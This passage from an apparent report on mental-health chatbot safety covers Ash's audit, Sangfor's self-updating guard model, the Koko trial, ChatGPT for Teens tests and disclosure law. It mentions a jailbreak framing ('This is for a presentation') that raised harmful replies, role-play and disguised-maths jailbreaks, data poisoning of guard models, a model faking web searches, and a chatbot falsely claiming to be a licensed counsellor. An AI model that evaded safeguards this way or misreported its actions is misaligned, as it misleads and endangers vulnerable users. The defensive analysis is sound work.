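| Conversations sampled | 10,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
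| Judge's readings needed for a flag | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 | – |
| Flagged by the judge | 576 | 224 | 800 |
| Of these, also flagged by the classifier | 300 | 156 | 456 |
| Left for the psychologists | 276 | 68 | 344 |
| Risk confirmed by the psychologists | 45 | 35 | 80 |
| No crisis resources given | 3 | 0 | 3 |

All three misses concerned self-harm without suicidal intent. One user wrote only "SH", in the last message of the conversation. In another conversation, Ash persuaded the user to contact someone but gave no hotline number. In the third, it talked the user through an urge to self-harm, also without giving a number, and the user later left a grateful comment saying the urge had gone.

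Stamatis and colleagues report an end-to-end failure rate of 0.38%, which is 3 of the 800 conversations that the judge flagged, or 0.015% of all 20,000 conversations. Neither figure is a miss rate in the usual sense, which would count only conversations that involve risk. The psychologists found no risk in 264 of the 800, and excluding those raises the rate to 3 in 536, or 0.56%. Nobody checked the classifier's 456 flags, and if some were false alarms, the rate would be higher still.

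The researchers call their estimate a lower bound because the psychologists read only conversations that the judge had flagged. If the judge, the classifier and Ash all missed the same sign of risk, the audit missed it too. Nobody reviewed the other 19,200 conversations. Even if a review of a random 300 of them found no misses, the upper limit on the miss rate would still be 1%, or 192 conversations. The stricter rule for the December sample may also have hidden some misses, so the fall from three misses to zero is weak evidence of improvement.

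The audit is better evidence that the two systems complement each other. Among the conversations that the judge flagged, the classifier missed at least 15% of the real cases, but the conversational model gave crisis resources in 77 of those 80. One user had invented a code of shapes and colours that a tester would probably not have thought of, in which black meant thinking intensely about self-harm and red meant being about to do it. When the user later wrote only in code, the classifier did not flag it, but Ash interpreted it correctly and offered help.

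Four of the six authors work for Slingshot AI, so an independent replication would be valuable. The audit covered only suicide and self-harm, so it could reveal unfamiliar ways of expressing those risks, but not whether Ash encouraged delusions or gave dangerous diet advice. It also did not examine false alarms.

Stamatis and colleagues also ran Ash on published safety tests and found far higher failure rates than in real use. In one test, 0.4% of its replies to prompts about suicide and self-harm were harmful, rising to 10% when the user added "This is for a presentation." They take this as a sign that test sets can misjudge real performance, but the comparison is uneven. The tests used prompts chosen to be dangerous, left out the classifier and counted harmful replies, while the audit of real use covered ordinary conversations, included the classifier and counted missing crisis resources.

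### A safeguard that updates itself

Finding a failure helps users only once the developer fixes it. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard model at the Chinese company Sangfor whose retraining is largely automated.

The system looks for new kinds of harm by comparing each conversation with the guard model's training data. It converts the conversation into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and measures the average distance to the ten closest training examples. If this distance is greater than the same measure for 99% of the training examples, the system keeps the conversation and groups it with similar ones. When a group reaches 30 conversations, Sangfor's security team decides whether the group shows a new harm, a harmless change in use or noise. For new jailbreak techniques, the team relies on customers, its own red-team exercises,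 research papers and security forums.

Once the team confirms a failure, the update has four steps:

1. Language models write about 4,000 new examples, half harmful and half harmless. For a new kind of harm, the harmless ones are on the same subject, such as advice against gambling to set beside advice on how to bet.
2. Software checks the labels and keeps every example that the current guard model gets wrong or is unsure about, along with some of the easier ones.
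3. The system trains a fresh guard model on all the data it has kept so far.
4. It releases the new model if the F1 score on the new threat is at least 95% and no earlier threat has lost more than 5 points. Otherwise it trains the model further or writes new examples, and after repeated failures it hands the problem to a person.

These are the F1 scores for six of the threats:

| Threat, in order of update | Original model | Just before its own update | Just after |
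|---|---|---|---|
| Requests in classical Chinese | 72.7% | 72.7% | 96.7% |
| False claims about territory | 21.6% | 24.6% | 99.0% |
| Misinformation that could cause physical harm | 61.0% | 70.0% | 99.2% |
| Help with gambling | 52.4% | 60.0% | 98.6% |
| Role-play jailbreaks | 84.1% | 87.3% | 98.4% |
| Requests disguised as mathematics | 58.0% | 68.7% | 97.0% |

An update took 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours by hand. Between April and June 2026, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. It failed on attacks in a language with little training data. Scores on general safety tests changed little.

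The final scores are high partly because the release rule holds back any model that scores below 95%. The middle column is more informative about failures not yet observed, because it gives the guard model's score on each threat before it had trained on that threat. Earlier updates made the model only slightly better at recognising new threats. They raised its average score on the last five threats from 55% to 62%, and training on those threats then raised it to 98%.

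Someone therefore still has to find each threat before the 16 to 24 hours begin. Ming and colleagues say they learn of new kinds of harm mainly from customers, such as a bank that noticed the gambling requests. They don't report how many new kinds the automatic grouping found. If a failure happens once in 100,000 conversations, the system needs about three million conversations to collect a group of 30 examples, even if it recognises every example as unfamiliar. It also handles only single requests or exchanges, so it would miss harm that builds up over a long conversation.

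Ming and colleagues keep the human check to make it harder for attackers to corrupt the training data. Without this check, an attacker could send many similar messages to teach the guard model something false.

### Harm that no transcript contains

Even someone who reads every conversation can miss harm that happens away from the screen. In *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, an opinion article in *JMIR Mental Health*, Morrin and colleagues (2026) point to users who sleep badly, withdraw from other people or can't stop using a chatbot, even though none of its replies looks unsafe. A monitor that reads only transcripts may be unable to detect such harm (*d* = 0).

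The argument draws on psychiatric experience. Two people can write similar words in very different states of mind. The patients at highest risk sometimes say the least, while others whose thoughts are hard to follow may be in no danger. A transcript is therefore not enough to determine how a person is doing.

In Ash's third miss, the user reported feeling much better, but the audit counted the conversation as a failure because Ash gave no hotline number. The audit also counted a conversation as a success if a banner appeared, whether or not the user called anyone.

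Morrin and colleagues propose asking users after a conversation how certain they are of their beliefs, whether they would consider contrary evidence, how agitated they feel and how strongly they want to continue. Researchers would then track users' sleep and behaviour, and check whether those who needed support received it. Clinicians would report episodes they suspect a chatbot contributed to. Patients could choose to donate their transcripts, which researchers would ideally link to health records of hospital admissions, changes in medication and self-harm. Such sensitive data would need strict access controls, with names stored separately.

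These measurements need a comparison group, since people who already sleep badly may use chatbots more at night. Staged release could provide one if the developer chose at random who gets the new version first. If 20% of users normally sleep badly and the new version raises this to 22%, each group needs about 6,500 people for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Detecting a rise from 1 to 1.2 people per 1,000 would take about 430,000 in each group. Short questionnaires could therefore detect common harms fairly quickly, but detecting rare ones would require health records on a very large scale.

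### Learning from use, at the users' expense

Sheahan argues that "unknown unknowns" inevitably arise only when a model is exposed to the full range of real use. The user's private colour code and the sycophantic update both support this view. But developers can learn some of the same things without exposing anyone to a new model, by replaying old conversations with it. Williams and colleagues found in retrospect that replays would have revealed "calculator hacking" before GPT-5.1's release, where the model used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. This is encouraging, but it is a single example of a fairly common behaviour. Replays also can't show how users would have reacted to the new replies, or what they would have used a new feature for.

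The opposing view is that a developer who learns this way is experimenting on its users. How serious this objection is depends on the harm. A hundred clumsy recipes may be tolerable if they reveal a fault, but a hundred replies that encourage suicide are not. Mengesha argues more generally, in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, that learning by doing becomes undesirable or impossible as failures of advanced AI become more severe and leave less time to respond. The paper proposes that companies and public bodies state in advance how they will respond to particular failures. A chatbot developer could likewise decide before release which reports would make it withdraw the system, and who can order the withdrawal at night or on a weekend.

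The developer may also learn too little from each failure. In *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that repeated releases can work if the developer uses them to find the underlying problem, but compares patching one symptom after another to "sitting on a time bomb". Sangfor's scores give this criticism some support, since most of each improvement was specific to the threat the guard model had just trained on.

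Developers need to monitor a deployed system because no other method covers everything that people do with it. But monitoring is a poor first defence against severe harm. For that, the developer needs evidence from hazard analysis, simulations and replays before release, and then needs to release the system in small stages with close monitoring. Staff and healthy volunteers can take part in the earliest stages, but their use will not reveal failures that happen only to people in distress. The developer eventually has to offer the system to people in distress without knowing all the ways it may fail them.

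## What is owed to vulnerable people who are offered a prototype

Someone in distress who opens a new chatbot seldom knows how little its maker has tested it. The maker knows, and it also decides who gets access, whether anyone monitors the conversations, and how long to wait before offering the chatbot to people whom a bad reply could seriously hurt.

### Prototypes, finished products and research studies

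A prototype is a system that its maker offers to people before having the safety evidence expected of a finished product. The same system can be a finished product for one use and a prototype for another. Daniel Barron, a contributor to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *AI and Mental Health Care*, argues that safety always depends on a specific task. By that standard, Tessa became a prototype again, although nobody called it one, once its audience had changed and some of its replies were no longer scripted.

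The Belmont Report of 1979, which still shapes research ethics in the United States, distinguishes research, which is designed to test a hypothesis and add to general knowledge, from practice, which is meant to help a particular person. People who join a study are normally told its risks, given a chance to refuse and protected by an independent ethics committee, while people who use a finished product can rely on the evidence behind it. Users of a prototype may have neither those protections nor that evidence, even though its maker learns from them much as a researcher would.

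The commission had noticed a similar gap in medicine. It did not count every departure from standard treatment as research, but it wanted doctors to begin formal research on radically new procedures early. The law professor Hank Greely, another contributor to the Academy's collection, is stricter and would allow risky innovations outside research only after they had been proved safe and effective. He points out that a new technology is easiest to control before anyone knows what harm it does, and that by the time the harm is clear, many people have an interest in keeping it. On Greely's view, a maker could offer a risky prototype to people in distress only as part of a study.

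### Vulnerability as a group and as a circumstance

The Belmont commission mostly described vulnerability as a trait of whole groups. It worried that researchers would keep turning to racial minorities, poor people, the very sick and people in institutions because they were easy to recruit or manipulate. An ethics committee can check a list of groups quickly, but *Ethical challenges in global health-related stigma research* warns that once a committee labels a population vulnerable, it usually protects those people by excluding them, and the label is hard to remove.

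The bioethicist Florencia Luna proposed thinking of vulnerability as layers. *Vulnerability in the Context of Migration* retells her example of a woman who is not inherently vulnerable but becomes vulnerable in a country that restricts women's reproductive rights. If she is also poor and cannot read, she has further layers of vulnerability that a wealthy, educated woman in the same country lacks.

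According to *Situational vulnerability within mental healthcare*, a layer of vulnerability is a disposition that makes harm more likely in a particular setting. Its source may be internal, such as an illness, or external, such as a policy. A trigger is the condition that turns the disposition into harm. Some layers have cascading effects, creating or worsening others. *Investigating assumptions of vulnerability*, which discusses the exclusion of psychiatric inpatients from genetic research, emphasises that layers can come and go one at a time. The maker of a prototype may therefore be able to remove a layer without turning the person away.

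The Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's rules for medical research, was first adopted in 1964, and its 2024 version has moved towards Luna's view. It states that vulnerability can depend on changing circumstances, and it calls on researchers to weigh the harm of excluding people against the harm of including them. It also forbids research unless the researchers are confident that they have adequately assessed the risks and can manage them. This condition is hard to meet for a chatbot because nobody can list the ways it might fail.

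### One prototype offered to three people

Suppose a charity has an eating-disorder chatbot with a safety layer like Reddy and Reddy's, and offers it to three people.

The first is an adult whom the charity pays to test the chatbot. She knows it is unfinished, because her job is to find its faults, and she has colleagues to talk to. She belongs to none of the traditional vulnerable groups, but she may have had an eating disorder, as Sharon Maxwell had before she tried Tessa, and she may be reluctant to stop if she needs the money. The charity can remove that second layer of vulnerability by paying her in full whenever she stops.

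The second is an anonymous person looking for help with an eating disorder. The illness makes a calorie target more dangerous, and anonymity prevents the charity from following up. A single bad reply late at night could trigger harm. A refusal could also start a cascade, in which the person feels too ashamed to tell anyone else and nobody notices the illness getting worse.

The third is 15. Most 15-year-olds have less experience than adults in judging advice, and in many places a parent must agree to their treatment. In other ways they differ widely. One may be healthy, curious and close to her parents, while another may be ill and afraid of hers. A safeguard that alerts parents based only on age could help the first and endanger the second.

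Consent is only part of the difference between these people. *The concept of 'vulnerability' in research ethics* describes Kipnis's theory that every kind of vulnerability signals a possible problem with a person's ability to consent. But the person with an eating disorder may fully understand the risk and still be far more likely than the tester to come to harm.

### Why makers should disclose risks they cannot list

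The argument for disclosure has four steps:

1. The user bears the risk of failures that the maker has not found and therefore cannot list.
2. The maker knows that such failures are possible and how little testing it has done, but the user usually does not.
3. This information would matter to the user's choice. Someone who had it might decline, use the chatbot only for minor questions or ask a friend to keep an eye on things.
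4. A maker who withholds information that would matter to someone's choice undermines that person's consent to the risk.

The maker cannot describe risks it cannot foresee, but it has to disclose that they exist.

The third step matters most. Few people would care that a recipe generator might fail in unexpected ways, so a brief warning is enough there, but someone with an eating disorder has much more reason to care. The Belmont commission reached a similar conclusion for research. It wanted volunteers to know, when deciding whether to take part, that a procedure might not be fully understood, and it allowed researchers to withhold information only if the undisclosed risks were minimal.

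The maker should tell the user what it has and hasn't tested, that unforeseen harm is possible, and how to stop, report a problem and reach a person. Users' reports help the maker find new failures sooner.

Alison Darcy, who launched the mental-health chatbot Woebot in 2017, treats any misunderstanding about what a new service can do as a safety problem. Woebot told users repeatedly, and again when it detected worrying language, that it was a robot, that it was not a crisis service and that nobody was reading their messages in real time. Darcy reports in the Academy's collection that Woebot reached more than 1.5 million people and that the company detected no serious adverse events. Frank notices are evidently practical at that scale. The safety record is harder to interpret, because the company could count only events it learned of through reports, surveys and transcripts, and because it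 took many other precautions.

### Objections to disclosure

A warning that unforeseen harm is possible tells the user very little by itself, since that is true of any product. But the maker can add that it tested the chatbot on 50 computer-generated requests and never tried it with people in crisis. Those facts distinguish this chatbot from one that has passed 50,000 realistic tests.

Others fear that makers will use warnings to shift the burden to the user. The linguist Emily Bender, criticising a trial by the mental-health service Koko, asked whether the company was pushing all the accountability onto its users. *Is This Chatbot Safe and Evidence-Based?* (Parks, 2025) describes a Character.AI chatbot that claimed to be a licensed counsellor who had practised since 1999, with a small warning at the bottom to treat everything it wrote as fiction. This left users to correct a false claim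 that the company could have removed. Disclosure gives users information they are entitled to, but the maker still has to test the system, watch for failures, repair them and answer for the harm.

A third objection, that people in distress cannot use a warning, is partly true. Makers can help by keeping the warning short and showing it at the moment of choice, and illness does not automatically prevent people from deciding for themselves. But some people will be unable to take the warning in, and the maker cannot rely on their consent either. The objection therefore justifies adding other protection but not omitting the warning.

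The hardest objection to answer is that a warning may deter people who have no other help. Parks quotes a patient who says the alternative to a chatbot is nothing, as "the majority of patients receive no care at all." In a poll described in KFF Health News' *Your New Therapist*, the share of adults who said they used AI tools was about twice as high among those without health insurance as among those with it. Nearly 60% of adults who had used a chatbot for mental health did not follow up with a professional, although the figure does not show how many wanted to.

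Parks and colleagues, who all worked for a company that makes such a chatbot, conclude that withholding digital help may be riskier than offering it. That may be true of a well-tested system, but nobody yet knows whether a prototype is better than nothing. The same patient also said they would never trust these chatbots in the hands of an average consumer, because they themselves knew enough about therapy to ask for the right things. A maker can make the warning less of a deterrent by listing other sources of help beside it and by testing which of several honest wordings drives the fewest people away.

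### When a warning is not enough

Some people should not get access to a prototype yet, however good the notice is. Excluding them makes sense if a failure could be severe and the maker can learn the same things from people at less risk. The Declaration of Helsinki applies a similar test to research with people in situations of particular vulnerability. Woebot's makers screened people, where necessary, before their first conversation. An anonymous service can screen people only by asking them about themselves, and some will give false answers. The maker should also direct the people it excludes to help that is available now, so that they are not simply rejected again.

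Permanently excluding vulnerable people is also dangerous, because makers would never have evidence about how a chatbot responds to teenagers or people who are ill, and many of them will use the general version anyway. Some failures appear only among people in distress, and a maker can look for those in a supervised trial. Nicholas Jacobson, whose team ran a randomised trial of the therapy chatbot Therabot, recommends that trained staff review conversations during a trial and step in when necessary. Staff may need a way to contact users, which can reduce the privacy of people who would otherwise be anonymous, and the maker has to disclose that too.

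Delay is right if a severe failure is plausible and nobody could intervene in time, but waiting also has risks. Darcy describes a safety committee with an outside physician, a head of monitoring and 24-hour reporting deadlines, and warns that companies may be tempted to behave as if they were unregulated if doing the right thing becomes too slow and expensive. Her warning is a good reason to match the precautions to the risk, but it does not make an untested chatbot any safer.

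In the example, the charity could offer its chatbot to the paid tester with a notice and the right to stop. The person with an eating disorder should have access only while staff are supervising. The 15-year-old should wait until the charity has evidence from adults. She should then take part in a supervised trial, with her own agreement and, where it is safe to ask for it, a parent's.

### The Koko trial

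On Koko's service, people with emotional problems receive messages of support from other users. In October 2022, Koko let the people writing these messages ask a bot for a draft, which they could edit, send or reject. The bot used GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. Vice's *Startup Uses AI Chatbot to Provide Mental Health Counseling* (2023) reports that Koko's co-founder Rob Morris announced the results on Twitter the following January. The trial had provided support to about 4,000 people and involved more than 30,000 messages. Recipients rated the AI-assisted messages more highly than those people wrote alone, and response times halved to well under a minute. But Morris wrote that the approach "didn't work" once people found out that a machine had helped to write the messages.

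Many readers concluded that Koko had deceived its users, but Morris replied that they had misunderstood. In Gizmodo's *A Mental Health App Tested ChatGPT on Its Users*, he explains that the "people" in his tweet were himself and his team. Koko had introduced the bot to users when they joined, and each assisted message carried a note that it was written in collaboration with the bot. He told Vice that everyone consents when they use the service, that the trial added no risk and collected no identifying information, and that a university would have classed it as exempt from the usual consent rules. Koko withdrew the feature after a few days because the messages felt sterile. Morris later told Hepburn, in *Mental Health Tech Expert Says AI Can Help People*, that both writers and recipients had opted in.

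Even if all of this is accurate, the disclosure he describes was incomplete. The note told recipients that a bot had helped, but not that Koko was trying out something new or how Koko had tested it. Koko also promised on its Discord server, where the service ran, to connect users with "real people who truly get you." Koko could check the claim that the trial added no risk only by running the trial. High ratings do not show that the claim was true, because people may like a reply that is bad for them.

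The human writers were a safeguard, and probably a better one than many chatbots have. But Morris noticed that some messages seemed largely unedited, and a writer who answers in well under a minute has little time to check a draft. According to a report in the AI Incident Database, Koko said that most of the more than two million people who had used its service were adolescents. Many recipients may therefore have been too young to consent on their own.

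No independent ethics committee reviewed the trial, and Gizmodo reports that a private company like Koko did not need such a review. The ethicist Arthur Caplan argues in *Hidden Use of ChatGPT in Online Mental Health Counseling Raises Ethical Concerns* that people with mental-health problems need both clear consent and independent review. The psychiatrist John Torous told Gizmodo that anyone who departs from standard care should "overly disclose" what they are doing. He also observed that companies in this field often leave failed experiments unpublished, though Morris did publish the result and his reasons for withdrawing the feature.

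### ChatGPT for Teens

OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August 2026 as a regular part of its product. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, users who say they are 13 to 17, or whom its system estimates to be under 18, get this version automatically. It has stricter content rules, study tools and parental controls, including alerts to parents who have linked their account to their child's.

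The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the advocacy group Common Sense Media, had already tested ChatGPT on teenage accounts that summer. It repeated the tests after the launch, for a total of more than 4,000 prompts. *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), which the institute published in October, rated the product an "unacceptable risk" and asked OpenAI to keep teenagers off ChatGPT until it was safe.

Several of ChatGPT's safeguards worked. It refused explicit sexual role-play and generally gave no instructions for self-harm. It would not give a minimum number of calories to a 13-year-old who wanted to restrict her eating, and it refused to help her hide her behaviour from her mother. It handled these questions about eating much better than Tessa did.

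It was less reliable at directing teenagers to help. Psychiatrists had decided in advance that 201 of the mental-health prompts called for a crisis resource, and the testers counted what the replies contained:

| The reply | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Names a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Refers the user to a specific kind of professional | 68% | 58% |
| Gives any resource (a hotline, a professional or general medical help) | 77% | 74% |
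| Encourages the user to tell a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

With 201 prompts, chance could easily explain the fall from 77% to 74%, but it is a less likely explanation for the fall in mentions of hotlines. The new settings may not have caused that fall, since OpenAI could also have changed the underlying model between the two rounds. The institute's headline finding, that ChatGPT missed more than one in four warranted referrals, does not count advice to tell a trusted adult, which became more common.

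The parental alerts caused the sharpest dispute. Testers created more than a dozen new accounts, linked each to a parent's account and played teenagers who spoke openly about suicide, self-harm or disordered eating for up to an hour, but no alerts arrived. Longer tests, which ran for weeks, produced four alerts. The two before the launch arrived three hours and three days after the first serious disclosure, and the two after the launch arrived within an hour of it.

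OpenAI objected that alerts start working only about three hours after accounts are linked, and told ABC News (*Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised*, 2026) that most of the testing may have finished before then. The institute replied that some accounts had been linked for less than three hours and others for longer, but it did not publish how many were in each group. If only five accounts were ready, five conversations without an alert would still be compatible with alerts arriving in up to 45% of such cases, which would make the safety feature poor but not useless.

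According to the institute, alerts depend on weeks of worrying history, not on how serious a message is. Four alerts are too few to establish this. One of them dates from 28 August, three days after the second round of testing began, which doesn't fit the explanation well unless the account involved predated that round.

Parents had reason to complain whichever explanation is right. OpenAI mentioned the three-hour delay on its help pages only after reviewing the assessment. It also announced alerts about eating disorders on 18 August but did not start them until 10 September. A parent who relied on either feature could not have known that it was not working yet. These limits were foreseeable, and OpenAI had the kind of information that, under the argument for disclosure, a maker must share.

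Teenagers need to know about the alerts too. On one linked account, ChatGPT told a tester that it would not contact her parents, although alerts were on. Another tester, posing as a 14-year-old with an abusive father, wrote that he would kill her if he found out. For her, a working alert could have triggered harm. A teenager in that position should know in advance who will get the alert, and have another adult to turn to.

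OpenAI disputed other findings too. *Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026) reports the company's claim that, in its data from many more users, hotlines appeared more often for under-18s during the test period. OpenAI also said that estimating a user's age can take up to two weeks. The institute's testers used accounts registered to adults for only seven days, so their failure to trigger teen mode does not refute that claim. But they had told ChatGPT that they were 13, and its replies acknowledged this while the account stayed in adult mode. A parent who saw those replies might wrongly assume that the teen protections were on.

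Common Sense Media receives funding from OpenAI and other companies whose products it tests, and OpenAI has an interest in defending its product. Publishing the results for each safeguard would let outsiders judge better. In NPR's *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards* (2026), the psychologist Mitch Prinstein, who was not involved in the tests, urges companies to think carefully "before we're experimenting on kids."

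### Whether people understand warnings

A notice is useful only if people understand it, and the teen assessment gives indirect evidence on whether they would. After the launch, ChatGPT's replies were about half as long but harder to read. On the same mental-health prompts, their average reading level rose from US grade 8.1 to 9.7, and the share written at ninth-grade level or above rose from 35% to 64%. Most 13-year-olds are in seventh or eighth grade. One reply to a user with signs of psychosis mentioned a "phantom smell (phantosmia)" and other neurological causes.

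These grades come from the Flesch-Kincaid formula:

grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

The formula measures only the length of words and sentences. A difficult idea written in short words gets a low grade, and a frightened reader may not take in even an easy sentence. A low grade also doesn't show that anyone reads the notice. Morris said that Koko's recipients could decide whether to read the note about the bot. The institute worries that teenagers will stop noticing crisis advice if they see it too often. ChatGPT gave a crisis resource in reply to 27 of 30 questions about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), none of which needed one.

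A maker should therefore test its notice as it would test a filter. It could ask people to explain in their own words whether the chatbot might give harmful advice, whether anyone is reading the conversation and how to reach a person. If 59 out of 59 people answered correctly, the maker could be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of similar readers would misunderstand. The test group should include people who have recovered from an eating disorder, since the maker's staff already know the answers.

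### A model notice

The charity in the example could show this notice to adults before their first conversation, and keep it one tap away afterwards:

> We are still testing this chatbot, and you are one of the first people to use it. It is a computer program, not a person. A safety check reads each answer before you see it and tries to stop harmful ones. We tried the check on 50 computer-written requests for strict diets or other harmful advice, and it stopped all 50. It could still miss up to 6 in 100 requests like those. We have not tested it in long chats or with people in crisis, and we do not know how often it blocks safe questions. The chatbot may harm you in ways we have not thought of. Our staff read along while you chat, but they can miss things too. You can stop at any time, and you can get our help without the chatbot. Press Report if an answer seems wrong or makes you feel worse.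 Press Person to talk to one of us now. If you are in danger, call 911.

The notice has about a third-grade reading level. "6 in 100" is the rounded 95% upper limit on the failure rate after 50 tests with no failures. Some readers will take it as the expected rate, but leaving it out would make "stopped all 50" sound like a guarantee. The charity can use these figures only if its chatbot and safety check are the ones that were tested. If it uses a different language model, it has to repeat the test.

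Because there is so little evidence, the charity should open the chatbot to people with eating disorders only while trained staff are on duty to read along, as promised, and should close it at night. If it cannot afford that, it should use only paid testers for now.

The charity must also rewrite the notice whenever the system changes. If NEDA had posted an accurate notice about the scripted version of Tessa, that notice would have become false when the supplier switched on generated answers.

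## What the law requires makers to disclose

The charity's notice discloses more than the law requires. As of December 2026, neither US federal law nor EU law expressly requires a chatbot's maker to tell users which dangers it never tested its safeguards for. Some rules come close to requiring this, but each protects people only in a particular legal role, such as research subject, consumer or patient.

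Suppose a company builds a chatbot for people worried about their eating, and a charity offers it free on its website. Like Tessa in its last months, the chatbot writes some of its own answers. The company has tested the safety layer on 50 computer-written requests and now wants to test it with real users. What the company must tell those users depends mostly on who pays for the trial and how the company describes the product.

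### Research subjects in the United States

American research law refers to risks that nobody can identify yet. It has two main sets of rules. The Common Rule protects people in research that a participating federal agency conducts or funds, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has its own rules for clinical studies of the products it regulates.

The Common Rule and the FDA's regulations both require researchers to describe the reasonably foreseeable risks. "When appropriate", researchers must also state that the treatment or procedure may involve risks that are "currently unforeseeable". Montgomery College's *Revised Common Rule Elements of Informed Consent* reproduces the Common Rule's wording of this second requirement, 45 CFR 46.116(c)(1). The FDA's wording, 21 CFR 50.25(b)(1), is almost identical in the Code of Federal Regulations (2012).

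The words "when appropriate" leave the decision to researchers and their ethics committee. A committee could hardly call the statement inappropriate in a study that gives an untried chatbot to people with eating disorders, but one general sentence would satisfy the rule, and the researchers would not have to add that they had tried only 50 requests. The Common Rule also requires researchers, where appropriate, to promise to pass on significant new findings that might make someone want to leave the study. They can't use the consent form to make people sign away their legal rights.

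A company that tests its own product with its own money usually falls outside the Common Rule because no federal agency is involved. The rule defines research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalizable knowledge, so the company may also argue that it isn't doing research because it only wants to improve its chatbot. The FDA's rules apply whoever pays, but only if the chatbot is a medical device or another product the agency regulates. A few states go further. Maryland, for example, applies the federal standards to all research on people, including privately funded research.

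In most states, the company could run its trial without mentioning unforeseeable risks. If a university joined the trial and a federal agency paid for it, users would have a right to informed consent, and the ethics committee would have to consider whether to include a statement about those risks.

### People who take part in European tests

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets its strictest requirements for "high-risk" AI systems. Article 2(8) mostly exempts research and testing before launch, but the exemption doesn't cover tests on people in real-world conditions (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Articles 60 and 61 set the conditions for such tests when the system is high-risk and the maker works outside a regulatory sandbox, a test programme that an authority supervises.

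The maker must submit a test plan to the national authority, which has 30 days to object unless national law requires explicit approval. A test may last up to six months and can be extended once by up to six more. Qualified people must oversee it, and the maker must report serious incidents. Participants can leave at any time without giving a reason. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 141*, which reproduces the Act's explanation of these rules, mentions the possible consequences of such testing for individuals.

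The consent rule requires surprisingly little disclosure. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 61*, the maker must explain the nature and aims of the test and the "possible inconvenience" of taking part. The article lists no duty to describe risks of harm. "Inconvenience" understates what could happen to someone with an eating disorder who follows a chatbot's advice to eat less.

Makers must also tell participants how to have the system's predictions, recommendations or decisions reversed or disregarded. This works well for a test of software that screens job applications, because an employer can reconsider a rejection, but a chatbot's maker cannot make a user forget a calorie target the chatbot has given them.

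Article 60 requires appropriate protection for people who belong to vulnerable groups because of their age or disability. It therefore covers the 15-year-old in the earlier example, but it covers the adult with an eating disorder only if the illness counts as a disability. It may not cover someone who is simply in distress. The clause doesn't specify what protection is appropriate.

Whether these articles apply to the company's chatbot depends on its purpose. The Act lists high-risk uses in an annex, and WilmerHale's *Measures in Support of Innovation in the European Union's AI Act* (2024) gives biometrics, education and employment as examples. Advice about eating is not on the list. In July 2026 the European Union amended Article 60 to also cover high-risk AI in products such as medical devices. If the company offers its chatbot as a treatment for bulimia, Article 60 will probably apply,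 and the EU's separate rules on medical-device studies require the company to explain risks as well as inconveniences. If the company offers it as a wellness service, neither set of consent rules is likely to apply.

The amendments delayed most obligations for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for the uses in the annex and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. They did not delay Articles 60 and 61, and Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including real-world testing and conformity assessment provisions* records that Article 60 began to apply on 2 August 2026. However, the amendments did delay the article that defines "high-risk", so a maker might argue that there are no high-risk systems to test yet. That argument looks weak, because Article 60 refers directly to the lists of uses and product laws.

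A bigger gap is that Article 60 covers only tests before launch. If the company launches its prototype instead, the people who use it are customers, not test subjects, and have no right to the consent procedure.

Under the amended Article 25, one of the delayed provisions, when one firm turns another's AI system into a high-risk one, the original supplier must tell the new provider about "known limitations and failure modes". Suppliers can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that nobody may change their system into a high-risk one. The rule would probably not have helped NEDA, because Tessa's supplier made the change itself. Where the rule does apply, it covers only what the supplier already knows, and the supplier has to inform only the new provider, not users.

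### Consumers under state chatbot laws

Several US states now regulate chatbots that people use for company or emotional support. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* counts New York's law and California's SB 243 among the first on companion chatbots. Utah and Illinois passed laws in 2025 specifically on mental health.

| State | What users must be able to learn | What the law forbids |
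|---|---|---|
| California | That the chatbot is not human, if they might think it is; how the operator handles suicide and self-harm; that companion chatbots may not suit some minors | Running a companion chatbot without a protocol for suicide and self-harm |
| New York | That they are not talking to a human, at the start and at least every three hours | Running an AI companion without a protocol for suicidal thoughts and self-harm |
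| Utah | That a mental-health chatbot is AI, before first use, after a week away and whenever they ask | Selling users' identifiable health information, with some exceptions |
| Illinois | That a licensed therapist is using AI, in certain cases that need the client's consent | Offering therapy by AI without a licensed professional |

None of these four laws requires an operator to tell users what it has not tested its safeguards for.

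California's law comes closest among the mandatory rules, because operators must publish details of their self-harm protocol. But *Companion chatbots* (California Legislature, 2025) doesn't require them to publish test results. An operator could explain that a filter checks every message and directs people in danger to a crisis line, without saying how many of those people's messages the filter misses.

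From July 2027, operators must also report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. No one can calculate a miss rate from these numbers either, because a service that made 500 referrals may have overlooked five people or 5,000.

The eating-disorder chatbot might not count as a companion chatbot under SB 243. The definition covers systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations, but excludes those used only for customer service. A chatbot that offers friendly support over eight sessions might qualify even if one that answers single questions about treatment does not. Even if the chatbot qualifies, the protocol the law requires has to cover only suicidal thoughts, suicide and self-harm. A court would have to decide whether a calorie target given to someone with anorexia is self-harm content.

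Under SB 243, users injured by an operator's violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. They can't sue merely because the operator didn't disclose its testing, since the law doesn't require that disclosure.

Utah's law covers chatbots that use generative AI if a reasonable person would believe they can provide therapy or help with a mental-health condition. It excludes chatbots that give only scripted output. Such a law would therefore probably not have covered Tessa as its designers wrote it, but might have covered it once it gave generated answers. A disclosure duty that begins when a supplier turns on generative AI would have helped NEDA's users, although they would have learned only that Tessa was AI.

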